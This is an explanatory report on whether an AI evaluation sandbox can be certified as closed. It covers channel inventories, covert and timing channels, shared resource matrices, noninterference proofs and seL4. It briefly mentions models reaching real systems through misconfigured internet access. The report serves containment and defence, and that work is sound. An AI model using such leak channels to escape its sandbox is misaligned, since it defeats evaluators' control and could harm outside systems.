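# Can an AI sandbox be certified as a closed system by listing every channel?

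## What "closed system", "sandbox" and "channel" mean

An AI sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep the AI agents being evaluated inside it from reaching or affecting anything outside. Developers and outside evaluators use sandboxes to test what a model can do, including things it shouldn't do on the open internet. In cybersecurity tests, they often reduce the model's usual safeguards, because they learn little about its ability to attack if it refuses to try. The safety of such a test then depends largely on the sandbox.

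One way to show that a sandbox is fit for its purpose would be to list every path by which anything could enter or leave, including accidental ones, and have someone certify that the system is otherwise closed. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what "closed" means. The word has at least two technical meanings, which are easy to confuse.

### The sandbox and its boundary

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It issues commands, reads and writes files, and calls other programs. In a typical evaluation, the tools run on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with other software), and the agent may also reach a few services, such as a practice target for a hacking exercise. The model itself, a very large neural network, usually runs elsewhere, on its developer's servers. A control program, called the harness, sends the model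 the text of the task. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it inside the sandbox and sends back the output. This repeats until the agent finishes or the evaluator stops it.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners for roughly this arrangement. By default, a cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's API (application programming interface, which other programs use to send the model requests). The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and someone checks the configuration before every evaluation.

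Even this strict arrangement has a deliberate opening. Whatever the agent reads in the sandbox goes out to the model's servers, and every action it takes comes in from them. If the boundary, which decides what counts as inside, is drawn around the virtual machine, then the model runs outside it and the busiest connection in the set-up crosses it at every step. If the boundary also includes the model's servers, that connection is internal, but the certifier has to account for a data centre that may be serving other users at the same time. A still wider boundary would include the staff who read the transcripts afterwards and act on them.

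None of these is the true boundary. *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2023) calls system boundaries "subjective and fluid", and MIT OpenCourseWare's engineering course notes, *Some useful definitions*, allow a boundary to be conceptual rather than tangible. But the claim that a sandbox is closed has no definite meaning until someone chooses a boundary, because the same machines doing the same things can be open under one boundary and closed under another.

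*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for evaluating AI systems under bounded risk. It models a sandbox as eight components: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs an experimenter can vary, the monitors, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence and the residual risk, which covers what crosses the boundary despite the controls. This usage is wider than the one that matters here, since it includes driving simulators and supervised field trials, but residual risk is still relevant because an advocate of certified closure would want to claim there is none.

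### Two meanings of "closed"

In the engineering sense, a closed system is a bounded system whose inputs are all known and whose resultants are all either known or knowable within a specific time. A resultant is anything the system produces or causes because of its inputs.

This definition has spread through a general encyclopedia entry that cites no source for it, and no textbook or standard seems to state it in that form. Published definitions tend to be simpler. In MIT OpenCourseWare, a closed system is one that does not interact with its environment. Shadab and colleagues, summarising the systems-theory literature, give the usual definition as a system with no inputs and no outputs, and concede that perhaps only the entire universe qualifies.

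They therefore propose two relaxations, and one of them, functional closure, is fairly close to the encyclopedia's idea. A functionally closed system may have inputs and outputs, provided that they belong to a fixed minimal set. No other input influences the system's behavior, and no other output affects the outside. The minimal set is much like a channel inventory, a list meant to contain every channel across the boundary and what each may carry. Shadab and colleagues are not optimistic about finding such systems in practice. Unless the boundary encloses everything, the surroundings have to split into a part that matters to the system and a part that doesn't, and they judge that assumption invalid for most complex environments.

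Their other relaxation, informational closure, uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write S for the system's present state, S′ for its next state, and E for the present state of the environment. The system is informationally closed when

I(S′; E | S) = 0

This means that someone who already knows the system's present state would learn nothing more about its next state by looking at the environment. The condition leaves a large gap for a sandbox because it restricts only what comes in. A transmitter that ignores its environment and broadcasts its own contents would satisfy it. Ruling out leaks would also require the reverse condition, I(E′; S | E) = 0, where E′ is the environment's next state.

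The same one-sidedness appears elsewhere in systems theory. The communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, whose definition appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Closed System*, counts a system as closed if it has no input, whether or not it has output. For a sandbox, output is the main concern. Krippendorff also makes the useful point that a system can be closed to one kind of thing, such as matter and energy, and open to another, such as information.

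Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, sorts systems by what physically crosses the boundary:

| Type of system | Does energy cross? | Does matter cross? | Everyday approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | No | No | A good vacuum flask, for an hour or so |
| Closed | Yes | No | A sealed jar in a refrigerator |
| Open | Yes | Yes | A pan of soup boiling on a stove |

Some textbooks, including Herbert Callen's *Thermodynamics and an Introduction to Thermostatistics*, use "closed" for what the table calls isolated. Classical mechanics in effect does the same, where a closed system exchanges no matter and experiences no net external force. No system is strictly isolated, except possibly the universe as a whole, because gravity passes through any wall. A running computer is far from isolated because it draws electricity and gives off heat, either of which can carry information. If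 a fan blows air through the case, the machine is thermodynamically open.

The engineering definition depends on what someone knows, while the thermodynamic one depends on what physically crosses the boundary, whether or not anyone is watching. A system can meet either definition and fail the other. The till in a small shop is thermodynamically open because coins and notes go in and out all day, but it meets the engineering definition because the owner can account for all of them by closing time. A phone sealed in a waterproof pouch is thermodynamically closed because no matter gets in or out. It fails the engineering definition because radio waves, which are energy, pass through the pouch, and the owner has very little idea what the phone is sending and receiving.

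The phone shows why thermodynamic closure is the wrong requirement for a sandbox. A closed system can still exchange energy with its surroundings, and energy is enough to carry a message. Isolation would stop the message, but it would also stop evaluators from getting results, because, as Krippendorff observes, nobody outside can learn anything about a system that has no output. They want something closer to an old idea from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), a system that is open to energy but tight to information, with a few exceptions that they choose themselves.

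Under the engineering definition, whether a system is closed depends on which inputs and outputs someone chooses to count. The till is closed only because its owner has decided that money is the input that matters, and does not record warmth, dust or fingerprints. In the same way, an engineer who counts only network traffic might call a sandbox closed, while a colleague who also counts fluctuations in its power supply would not. The definition also allows a large amount of output, as long as someone can account for all of it in time. A usable certificate of closure would therefore have to state the boundary, the kinds of input and output that count, the time allowed to account for them, and how much each channel may carry.

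### Overt, covert and side channels

A channel is any path by which something inside the boundary can affect something outside, or the reverse. This definition covers more than paths that leak secrets. An agent that deletes a file on someone else's server has used a channel even if it revealed nothing.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *overt channel* as a communications path designed for the authorised transfer of data. The connection to the model's API is an example. An overt channel can still be dangerous, and people can overlook it. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, models reached real computer systems over ordinary internet access that a misconfiguration had left open.

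A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a program inside the sandbox can use to send information out. The idea comes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson's 1973 work on confinement, the problem of preventing a program from passing information to anyone but its authorised caller. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for makers and evaluators of high-security operating systems, collects five definitions. Under the last, a possible communication between two parties in the real system is covert if and only if the system's security policy forbids them to communicate.

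A change of policy can therefore change which channels are covert, even if the machine stays the same. Suppose two programs share a computer, and only one handles secret material. If the policy requires complete separation, any route between them in either direction is covert. Some of those routes become authorised if the policy instead lets the unclassified program send messages to the secret one. The National Computer Security Center cautions, however, that certain covert channels will exist under any policy. Still, anyone who lists some paths as permitted and others as covert has to assume a policy as well as a boundary.

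A side channel is a physical or timing effect of computation that reveals information, whether or not anyone intends to send it. The examples in NIST's *side channel* entry include execution time, memory use, variations in power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) defines a covert channel, in the narrow sense, as one where the sender and receiver collude, whereas in a side channel the sender is a victim that leaks information to an attacker in the normal course of its work. Because of this collusion, a covert channel is the worst case for how much information can get through. The two may well share the same underlying mechanism, though, and Ge and colleagues warn that an ingenious attacker might turn a covert channel into a side channel.

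They also keep an older division, between storage and timing channels, that cuts across this one. In a storage channel, one program leaves something that another can read later. In a timing channel, the sender conveys the message through when things happen or how long they take, and the sender and receiver need a shared time reference.

AI agents don't quite fit these categories. NIST's definition of *covert channel* requires two cooperating entities, but an agent in a sandbox may have no accomplice outside. The agent may also be both victim and sender, because its computation affects timing whatever it is trying to do, and a capable agent could in principle notice these effects. People compiling an inventory can hardly use the agent's intentions to decide which paths to include, so they have to list both kinds.

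### Testing, verification and certification

These words are often used loosely for any kind of checking, but a claim that a sandbox is closed means something different under each. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, a tester might try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox and record what happens.

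Verification means confirming with objective evidence that the object meets stated requirements. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly to mean a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification. Singh and colleagues use it to mean checking that an implementation correctly solves its specified model. They contrast it with validation, which means checking that the model represents the real thing well enough for the intended use.

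ISO/IEC distinguishes verification from validation differently. Verification confirms that claims about past events or existing results are true, while validation confirms only that claims about an intended future use are plausible. Someone could try to verify that nothing crossed the boundary during last Tuesday's run, but the claim that nothing will cross it next month can only be validated. ISO/IEC's version is more awkward for sandboxes, because anyone relying on a certificate wants the claim about the future.

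ISO's *Conformity assessment* page describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Singh and colleagues likewise reserve the word for formal attestation by a third party. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the object being assessed. A laboratory that checks its own sandbox is a first party, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. A laboratory that checks an outside evaluator's sandbox before letting its model be tested there is a second party, because it has an interest in using the sandbox. The check that Anthropic asks for before each evaluation is sensible, but it is not certification when the people running the test do it themselves.

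A certificate for a sandbox would be a signed statement that a defined system has a stated property under stated assumptions. There are four main views on whether anyone could honestly certify a sandbox as closed. The first and simplest is that engineers can list every channel, block each one or limit what it carries, and certify the result. The second distrusts lists and favours a mathematical proof that nothing done inside changes what an observer outside sees, a property called noninterference. The third is that a sandbox cannot be closed at all, because a running computer always exchanges energy with its surroundings. The fourth would replace the one-time certificate with testing that continues for as long as the sandbox is in use.

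## The case for listing and blocking every channel

The plan to find every path out of a program and block each one goes back at least to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a situation similar to an AI evaluation. A customer who wants to use somebody else's program has to give it confidential data, and worries that it will pass the data to the program's owner. If the program works badly, the customer can use the wrong answers as evidence and demand compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson therefore looked for safeguards that would prevent leaks.

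In a sandbox, the agent takes the place of the borrowed program and the evaluator takes the place of the customer. The analogy isn't exact, since the agent may have no owner outside the sandbox, but the engineering problem is much the same. Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program so that it could not leak, though not every program would still work under confinement. A program that tried to leak might get stuck.

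### Lampson's rules

Lampson collected examples of leaks. An obvious one is for the program to write the customer's data to a file that the program's owner can open later. Less obviously, the owner has to receive a bill for the program's use, and the amount could encode a few bits of the data. A busy program also slows down other programs on the same computer, and one of them could detect the slowdown.

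He sorted these paths into three categories. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the confined program can change and an unconfined program can read, at the time or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are not intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Later writers usually count hidden storage channels as covert too.

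A rule called *total isolation* would be enough to stop all of this. Under it, a confined program may not call any other program, where a call means any transfer of control that it causes. The program must also keep no memory between uses, or it could hold the data until its owner next ran it. Lampson judged the rule "quite impractical" because it forbids ordinary use of the operating system. A program calls the operating system even to open a file, and the operating system takes control without being called when it shares out processor time or moves data between memory and disk.

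He replaced it with *transitivity*: if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it not to leak or help anything else leak. In a sandbox, the agent's tools would be confined along with it, while the harness and the software that runs the virtual machine would have to be trusted.

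An operating system can be trusted in that way only if its designers list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", though he doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system. He treated his own examples as a sufficient list only for the sake of argument.

Blocking channels seemed to him easier than listing them. Once someone has found a storage channel, ordinary techniques can block it. For instance, if reading a file would visibly prevent another program from changing it, the operating system can give the reader a private copy, so the other program can't detect the read. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed *masking*, which means that the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. Companies already do this for bills by using purchase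 orders. The buyer works out the price from the seller's published terms, and the seller can only accept or refuse.

His last rule, *enforcement*, requires the operating system to hold the program to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity. This can take a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit how much information each covert channel can carry.

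Masking would suit some of a sandbox's channels. For example, an evaluator could fix the length of every run beforehand, so that the finishing time revealed nothing about what the agent did. But masking doesn't suit the connection between the sandbox and the model, because the test exists to find out what commands the agent will give, so the evaluator can't write them in advance. Anyone who wants to list and block every channel has to either include the model's servers inside the boundary or accept that connection as a permitted channel and limit it.

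### How to make the list

Lampson offered no procedure for finding channels, but Kemmerer supplied one ten years later in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*. For any hidden storage channel to work, the sender and receiver must both have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, the sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. They also need some way to start and to stay synchronized. A timing channel needs a shared attribute, a time reference, and a sender that can affect how long the receiver waits. Analysts can therefore list what is shared and check it against these conditions, instead of trying to imagine every possible trick.

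Kemmerer's main example is a small system in which processes (running programs) use files through eight operations. A process must lock a file before writing to it and open a file before reading it, and it can check whether a file is locked or open.

The analyst first lists the shared resources and the attributes of each, since one process may be able to see only whether a file is locked, while another sees only its size. The attributes become the rows of a table, and the operations become the columns. The analyst then reads the description of each operation and marks R where it reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. In a plain English description, words such as "if" and "checks" suggest that the operation reads an attribute, while "set" and "replace" suggest that it modifies one. The write operation, for example, changes a file's contents if the file is locked and the current process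 locked it. That gives two Rs and an M in the table below, which shows four of the full matrix's ten rows.

| Attribute of a file | Write | Read | Lock | Unlock | Open | Close | Ask if locked | Ask if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is locked | R | | R, M | R, M | R | | R | |
| Which process locked it | R | | M | R | | | | |
| Which processes have it open | | R | R | | R, M | R, M | | R |
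| Contents | M | R | | | | | | |

An operation counts as a reading, and gets an R in the table, only if the operation itself gives the caller information. Young's University of Texas lecture *Foundations of Computer Security* gives the example of an operation that creates a file if none of that name exists and otherwise does nothing. Afterwards the caller knows that the file exists, but would know this whether or not it had existed before, so the operation does not get an R.

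The next step adds indirect flows. The write operation reads whether the file is locked. The lock operation sets that attribute, but only after reading which processes have the file open. The result of a write can therefore depend on which processes had the file open earlier, even though the write operation does not read that directly, so the analyst adds an R for it in the write operation's column. The analyst repeats this process until no new entries appear. Kemmerer also describes a login operation that reads the password file and then records who is active. A later operation that reads only the record of active users might still reveal something about the passwords.

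Only rows that now contain both an R and an M can support a storage channel. In the example, five of the ten rows do. The analyst checks each reading in those rows and discards it if the two processes are allowed to communicate anyway, if the receiver would learn nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same process. Kemmerer classified 28 readings this way, and four remained as potential channels. They involve two attributes, whether a file is locked and which processes have it open.

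One of the four channels comes from a sensible precaution. Opening a file stops other processes from locking it, which helps prevent someone from changing the file while someone else reads it. But a process allowed only to read the file can then affect what happens to a process allowed only to write to it, even though the access rules gave the first process no approved way to send information to the second.

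The analyst still has to work out whether anyone could use a potential channel in practice, which Kemmerer admits takes imagination and insight. The analyst then estimates the channel's maximum rate and either blocks it, adds noise to slow it down, or ignores it.

Kemmerer's second example adds a clock and an operation that lets a process give up the processor early to the same system, which creates a timing channel. (Young's lecture limits the method to storage channels, but this example suggests that it can also find some timing channels.) A matrix therefore describes one version of one system, and someone has to update it after every change. But people who weren't involved in the security analysis can read the matrix and check it, which is a considerable advantage if others will rely on the certificate.

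The method has also worked on real system designs. Kemmerer and colleagues applied it to the design of a secure network front end, a computer that handles network traffic on behalf of another. They found several channels. The fastest could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case and a typical one could carry 20, though noise would make the rates much lower in practice. The designers then changed the system to block the channels or slow them down. Another team used a matrix on the Secure Ada Target, a high-security computer design, and found two channels, according to UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026). These cases show that a systematic search can find real channels that designers have missed. Kemmerer claimed only that the method increases assurance, without guaranteeing that the list is complete.

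### When governments required the search

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, required a search for covert channels for any security rating of B2 or higher. The ratings ran from division D up to division A, and some divisions had numbered classes. The Orange Book first appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard in December 1985.

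Class B2 required the developer to conduct "a thorough search for covert storage channels" and to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. The developer also had to document the results, test any measures that reduced the rates, and enable the system to record events that might indicate someone was using a storage channel. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels. Class A1, the highest, also required the analysis to use formal (mathematical) methods.

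These rules did not define what counted as thorough. The National Computer Security Center addressed this in its 1993 guide, NCSC-TG-030. Developers may choose their own method, but it cannot be ad hoc or undocumented, because independent evaluators must be able to apply it to the same material and get the same results. The guide represents each channel as a variable inside the system, the operations that can alter it, and the operations that can view it. A channel inventory for a sandbox could use much the same format.

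The guide compares four ways of finding channels, including Kemmerer's matrix and noninterference analysis, which is part of the case for proof. The other two trace how information flows through a program or its specification, statement by statement. If a program copies b into a, information flows from b to a. If the value of v determines what it copies, information also flows from v to a. A software tool can trace these flows and flag any that might break the security policy.

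Such tools raise many false alarms. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system made by Honeywell, 68 flows could not be proved legal, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms. Analysts can avoid most false alarms by using the fourth method, which takes into account the access checks that the system actually makes, but doing this by hand for the Secure Xenix operating system took two programmer-years. False alarms waste time, but for someone who wants a complete list they are better than missed channels, which make the certificate wrong.

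The results of a channel analysis depend on the material examined as well as the method. For three variables in Secure Xenix, the National Computer Security Center compared a matrix based on the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manual-based matrix missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The Center's guide therefore recommends analysing the source code even for class B2, where the Orange Book did not require it, and says a complete analysis should also cover the hardware.

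### The "exhaustive" search in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, the international standard that succeeded the Orange Book, once went further, at least in its written requirements. Version 2.3 (2005) defined three grades of covert channel analysis. At every grade, the developer had to search for channels, estimate the capacity of each, describe its worst-case misuse, and state the method and all assumptions. The evaluator then tested selected parts of the analysis. The lowest grade accepted an informal search, and the middle grade required evidence that the search was systematic, meaning structured and repeatable.

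The highest grade, called exhaustive, also required the developer to provide evidence that the search plan ensured that every possible way of looking for covert channels had been tried. This is probably the closest a major security standard has come to requiring a list of every channel. But the grade's stated objective was to identify the covert channels "that are identifiable", and the standard gave no test for deciding when a search had been exhaustive.

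The Common Criteria defined seven assurance levels of increasing rigour, none of which required an exhaustive search for channels. Level five required an informal search, and levels six and seven required a systematic one. A developer could still choose to do an exhaustive search.

The three grades disappeared in version 3.1 of the Common Criteria (2006), a major revision intended partly to remove evaluation work that contributed little to assurance. According to the *Transition Guide* (2008), which the US evaluation scheme, NIAP, wrote for vendors, covert channel analysis became part of general vulnerability analysis. It is relevant there only if the product's policy concerns information flow between security levels or keeping activity unobservable. The revision also dropped the requirement for developers to carry out their own vulnerability assessment. There was no longer a separate requirement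 for an exhaustive search, though this doesn't show that such a search had proved impossible.

The systematic grade got some use. Pulugurtha (2008), in *High Assurance Evaluations*, describes preparing the evidence for a firewall-type product, which controls what information may pass between networks and so is closer to a sandbox's boundary than a whole operating system. The team needed a method that worked from English-like descriptions, could grow as the design became more detailed, and was easy for others to review. They considered four and used Kemmerer's matrix, which proved appropriate. The 1993 guide's formulas for estimating rates did not, because they were based on processes taking turns on one computer, and the team had to work out separate formulas for the channels it found in network traffic.

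### Why a sandbox might suit the method

Much of the work in these cases came from the size and history of general-purpose systems. The National Computer Security Center describes a channel that exists because UNIX does not delete a directory that isn't empty. When a deletion fails, one user can learn that another, who may be handling secret material, has put files there. Designers could close the channel by changing this rule, but existing programs may depend on it.

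People building a sandbox can start with a much smaller matrix. They know what the sandbox is for, and they can deny everything by default and permit only a short list of requests. Each operation they leave out removes a column, and each resource the sandbox doesn't share with anything outside removes a row. The work shrinks quickly because the number of entries is the number of rows times the number of columns. A boundary with 30 shared attributes and 20 operations would have 600 entries, which a small team could check by hand. An operating system with 3,000 attributes and 300 operations would have 900,000.

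The inside of the sandbox can stay complicated. Kemmerer ignores channels between processes in the same protection domain (roughly, processes with the same access rights) because nobody is trying to keep them apart. An agent can therefore have the full set of ordinary software tools that a realistic test requires without adding anything to the matrix. This works only if the evaluator accepts that everything inside can communicate freely and analyses only the boundary.

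A laboratory can also avoid sharing hardware. The National Computer Security Center warns that as long as programs share processors, memory or other hardware, covert channels will appear however well the designers specify the software. If the sandbox has a computer to itself, no outside program can run on the same processor and measure how busy it is. Where some sharing is unavoidable, the designers can divide up memory in advance instead of allocating it on demand. The guide notes that this removes some channels but may hurt performance. An evaluator testing a dangerous capability has more reason to accept slower performance than the maker of a commercial operating system does.

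The certificate could then include the whole matrix, with a decision on each potential channel and the evidence that the block or limit works. An independent evaluator could rebuild the matrix from the same design documents and source code and look for differences.

Denying everything by default also makes some mistakes safer. If the builders forget to permit an operation that the agent needs, the boundary blocks it, a test fails and somebody notices. If they listed the operations to forbid instead, forgetting one would leave a path open without any sign of trouble. This protection covers only requests, which software can refuse. It does nothing about a shared resource that nobody listed, such as a common power supply, so the people compiling the matrix still need to list every resource (its rows), even if they can safely miss an operation (a column).

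## The case for proving that nothing else gets out

A channel inventory can contain only the channels that somebody has found. People who favour proof would rather skip the search and show that nothing an agent does in its sandbox, in any order and for any length of time, can change what an outside observer sees. Such a proof would rule out even channels that nobody had thought of. Testing can't do this because there are too many sequences of actions to try. An agent with only ten possible actions can combine them into ten billion sequences of ten.

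### Noninterference

The property to prove is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. The National Computer Security Center explains it by treating the system as an abstract machine with a state. Each input from a user may change the state and produces an output that only that user receives. One user is noninterfering with another if the second would receive the same outputs had the first never given the machine any input.

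Call the hidden party X and the observer Y. Let w be any sequence of inputs, starting from the machine's initial state and ending with an input from Y. Y(w) is the output that Y gets from that last input, and w/X is what remains of w after deleting all of X's inputs. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

In a sandbox, X would be the agent and Y an outside observer. Suppose the agent writes a file, the observer asks for the sandbox's status, the agent deletes the file, and the observer asks again. Removing the agent's two actions from the history leaves only the observer's two questions, and the second must get the same answer as it did in the full history. The formula covers the whole history, so a delayed message that changed only the answer to the observer's hundredth question would still break the rule.

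Taken literally, noninterference would, like isolation, leave the evaluator without results, so practical versions include a policy that permits some flows. An *intransitive* policy can let information pass from the agent to a gateway and from the gateway to the outside world, but never directly from the agent to the outside. The proof then has to show that nothing bypasses the gateway, but it doesn't settle what the gateway lets through.

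### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can check every sequence, but in 1984 Goguen and Meseguer proved a theorem that makes this unnecessary. Two states are *Y-equivalent* if Y gets the same output from the same input in either state, and if any further input given to both leads to states that are again Y-equivalent, so that Y can never tell them apart. According to their Unwinding Theorem, X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X takes every state to a state that is Y-equivalent to it.

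In practice, the analyst marks each of the machine's variables as visible or invisible to Y, and treats two states as equivalent if their visible variables match. There are then three things to prove, known as unwinding conditions:

1. What Y gets back depends only on visible variables.
2. An input from X never changes a visible variable.
3. Any input takes two states that look alike to Y to two states that still look alike.

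Comparing two runs of the machine shows why this is enough. Both start in the same state, but only the first includes X's inputs. Whenever X acts in the first run, the second condition keeps Y's view unchanged. Everyone else's inputs go into both runs, and the third condition ensures that the runs still look the same to Y. When Y asks for something, the first condition guarantees the same answer in both. The argument works for a sequence of any length, although the analyst has checked only single steps.

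The National Computer Security Center liked the method because it avoids false alarms and can deal with one operation at a time. But the method needs a formal specification or source code, and in 1993, when no suitable automated tools existed, the Center thought it might be impractical to do by hand for a system of significant size. The Center also called the method "optimistic", because the analyst sets out to prove that there is no interference. It thought the method was better suited to isolated components than to an operating system's kernel, where many variables are shared.

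### A two-state example

Suppose a sandbox contains a single private switch, initially off. The agent can only flip the switch, and an outside observer can only ask whether the sandbox is running.

| Switch | Reply to the observer | Time taken to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Off | "Yes" | 1 millisecond |
| On | "Yes" | 2 milliseconds |

At first, the observer sees only the reply. The reply is the same in both states, so the first unwinding condition holds. Flipping the switch changes nothing the observer can see, so the second holds. The third holds because both actions always lead to one of these two states, which look the same to the observer. The agent is therefore noninterfering with the observer, however many times it flips the switch.

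If the observer also has a clock, the output includes the time taken. Let w be one flip followed by one question. Y(w) is "yes, after 2 milliseconds", but Y(w/X) is "yes, after 1 millisecond". The two differ, so the observer can tell whether the switch is on.

The first proof was correct, and the machine hasn't changed. But the proof concerned an observer without a clock, and its first step is false for an observer who has one. If both replies had taken 1 millisecond, the property would have held for the new observer too, but the old proof wouldn't have shown it. The designers could fix the machine by holding every reply until 2 milliseconds had passed, then prove the property again with time included. They would need another proof for an observer who could also measure the machine's power consumption.

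### The proof for seL4

The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and processor time and leaves most other work to ordinary programs. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a policy on information flow. If someone divides the programs on a computer into partitions and specifies which partitions may send information to which, the kernel permits only those flows, subject to the proof's assumptions.

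They assumed that every program is malicious, cooperates with the others, and knows the kernel's code and configuration. These assumptions suit a sandbox well because nobody has to guess the agent's goals or capabilities.

The seL4 proof uses a property called *nonleakage*, which is a little weaker than the formula above. It hides a partition's contents, but not the fact that the partition has been active. There would be little point in hiding that, because seL4 runs partitions on a fixed schedule that all of them may know. The proof still works by unwinding. After each step, a partition's contents may depend only on its previous contents, the scheduler, and the partition that was running, if the policy lets the running partition send it information.

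Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification of the kernel, then relied on an earlier proof that the C code does only what the specification allows. Reusing that proof, which had taken about 25 person-years, saved a lot of work, but code can satisfy a specification and still leak secrets. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random number generator: if the specification requires only that a function return some integer, code that returns a secret integer satisfies it. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every choice that the specification left open and a user's program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

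The work also uncovered channels. seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of deleting a reference in one partition can depend on whether another partition still has one. Murray and colleagues restricted how people may configure the kernel and proved that the restriction was enough. Some of the channels surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. This is good evidence for the method, since the proof could not succeed until somebody had dealt with them, although a shared resource matrix might have found some of them too.

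That restriction is one of several conditions on which the result depends:

| Assumption | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| The compiler, start-up code, 450 lines of assembly code and hardware work correctly | The proof covers the C code and a model of the machine |
| Devices have no direct access to memory | They could otherwise read or change it without going through the kernel |
| Only the timer can interrupt the processor | The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's |
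| Nobody can remove a communication link between partitions | Both ends would notice, so even a one-way link would carry a signal back |
| Partitions cannot communicate through external devices | The model leaves such devices out |
| The initial configuration matches the policy | The proof starts after the system has been set up |

Because of its assumption about hardware, the proof could miss a channel. Murray and colleagues imagine someone adapting seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores inside the chip) and forgetting to clear them between partitions. One partition could then pass data to the next through those registers. If the kernel never read them, the proof might still succeed despite this obvious channel.

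The proof does not cover timing channels, because its model includes only a very coarse notion of time. Murray and colleagues knew that these channels existed. For example, a partition can run slightly past the end of its turn, and partitions share caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. The researchers argued that such channels could not be fully prevented on ordinary modern hardware, and that one could at best reduce how much information they carry.

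### Adding time to the proof

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) addressed this gap, noting that the seL4 verification had "no concept of time". It proposed proving that *time protection* works. Time protection is a set of mechanisms that Ge and colleagues had designed and built into an experimental version of seL4.

A processor works faster when it can reuse what it has recently stored, so a program's speed can reveal what ran before it. Time protection prevents this by having the kernel divide the larger caches among the partitions. The kernel can't divide the smaller caches and other records inside the processor core, so it erases them whenever it switches partitions. Erasing takes longer when there is more to write back to memory, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time, long enough for the worst case, before starting the next partition. This is the same fix as holding back every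 reply in the two-state example.

The kernel can do this only if the hardware lets it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested had no instruction to erase many of the records inside the core. Some of the processors also had no way to turn off the relevant feature, which left channels that the kernel could not close. Researchers have since added the missing instruction to an open-source processor design, using 0.4% more silicon, and it closed every timing channel they knew of on that processor.

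Buckley and colleagues then proved that a partition leaks nothing through the components in the model if the hardware meets a stated list of requirements and every address the partition might touch lies inside its own memory. The proof covers every possible order of accesses to those addresses, because nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor will order them. Manufacturers leave this open so that they can improve their designs. The result applies to a single processor core with partitions that are completely isolated from one another. It leaves out physical channels such as heat, power use, radio emissions and sound.

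Joining this result to the existing seL4 proofs has been slow. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that the original plan had broken a great many of those proofs, because it made the kernel's specification keep a changing record of touched addresses and many of the proofs depended on nothing changing. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others. The team now fixes the set of addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. This proof was still in progress for the abstract specification. There was also unfinished work to extend it to the C code, the subject of Liang's 2025 thesis, *Refining seL4's accounting of touched addresses for time protection*.

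A sandbox would also need at least one-way communication, which is hard to protect. If two partitions share memory, reading a message changes the cache, so the sender may be able to detect that the receiver has read it. According to Sison, copying the data between separate areas removes this channel but adds roughly 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. The team is working on faster methods that use new hardware.

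Proofs can also cover the hardware requirements. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design reveals nothing through timing beyond what a contract permits, which rules out any other timing channel in the design. Showing that the chip in the sandbox matches the design would still require another kind of evidence.

### Proving the software around the agent

An AI agent acts through its harness, so the harness is another natural thing to verify. In *Containment Verification* (May 2026), Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They wanted a guarantee that did not depend on the model behaving well, so they did not try to prove anything about the model.

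The model sends its choices to the framework through a typed action interface, which defines the kinds of action it may request and the details each request includes, such as which file to read. The verifier treats the model as a black box that could request any action the interface allows at any step. A proof that holds for this black box also holds for a much more capable model, or a hostile one.

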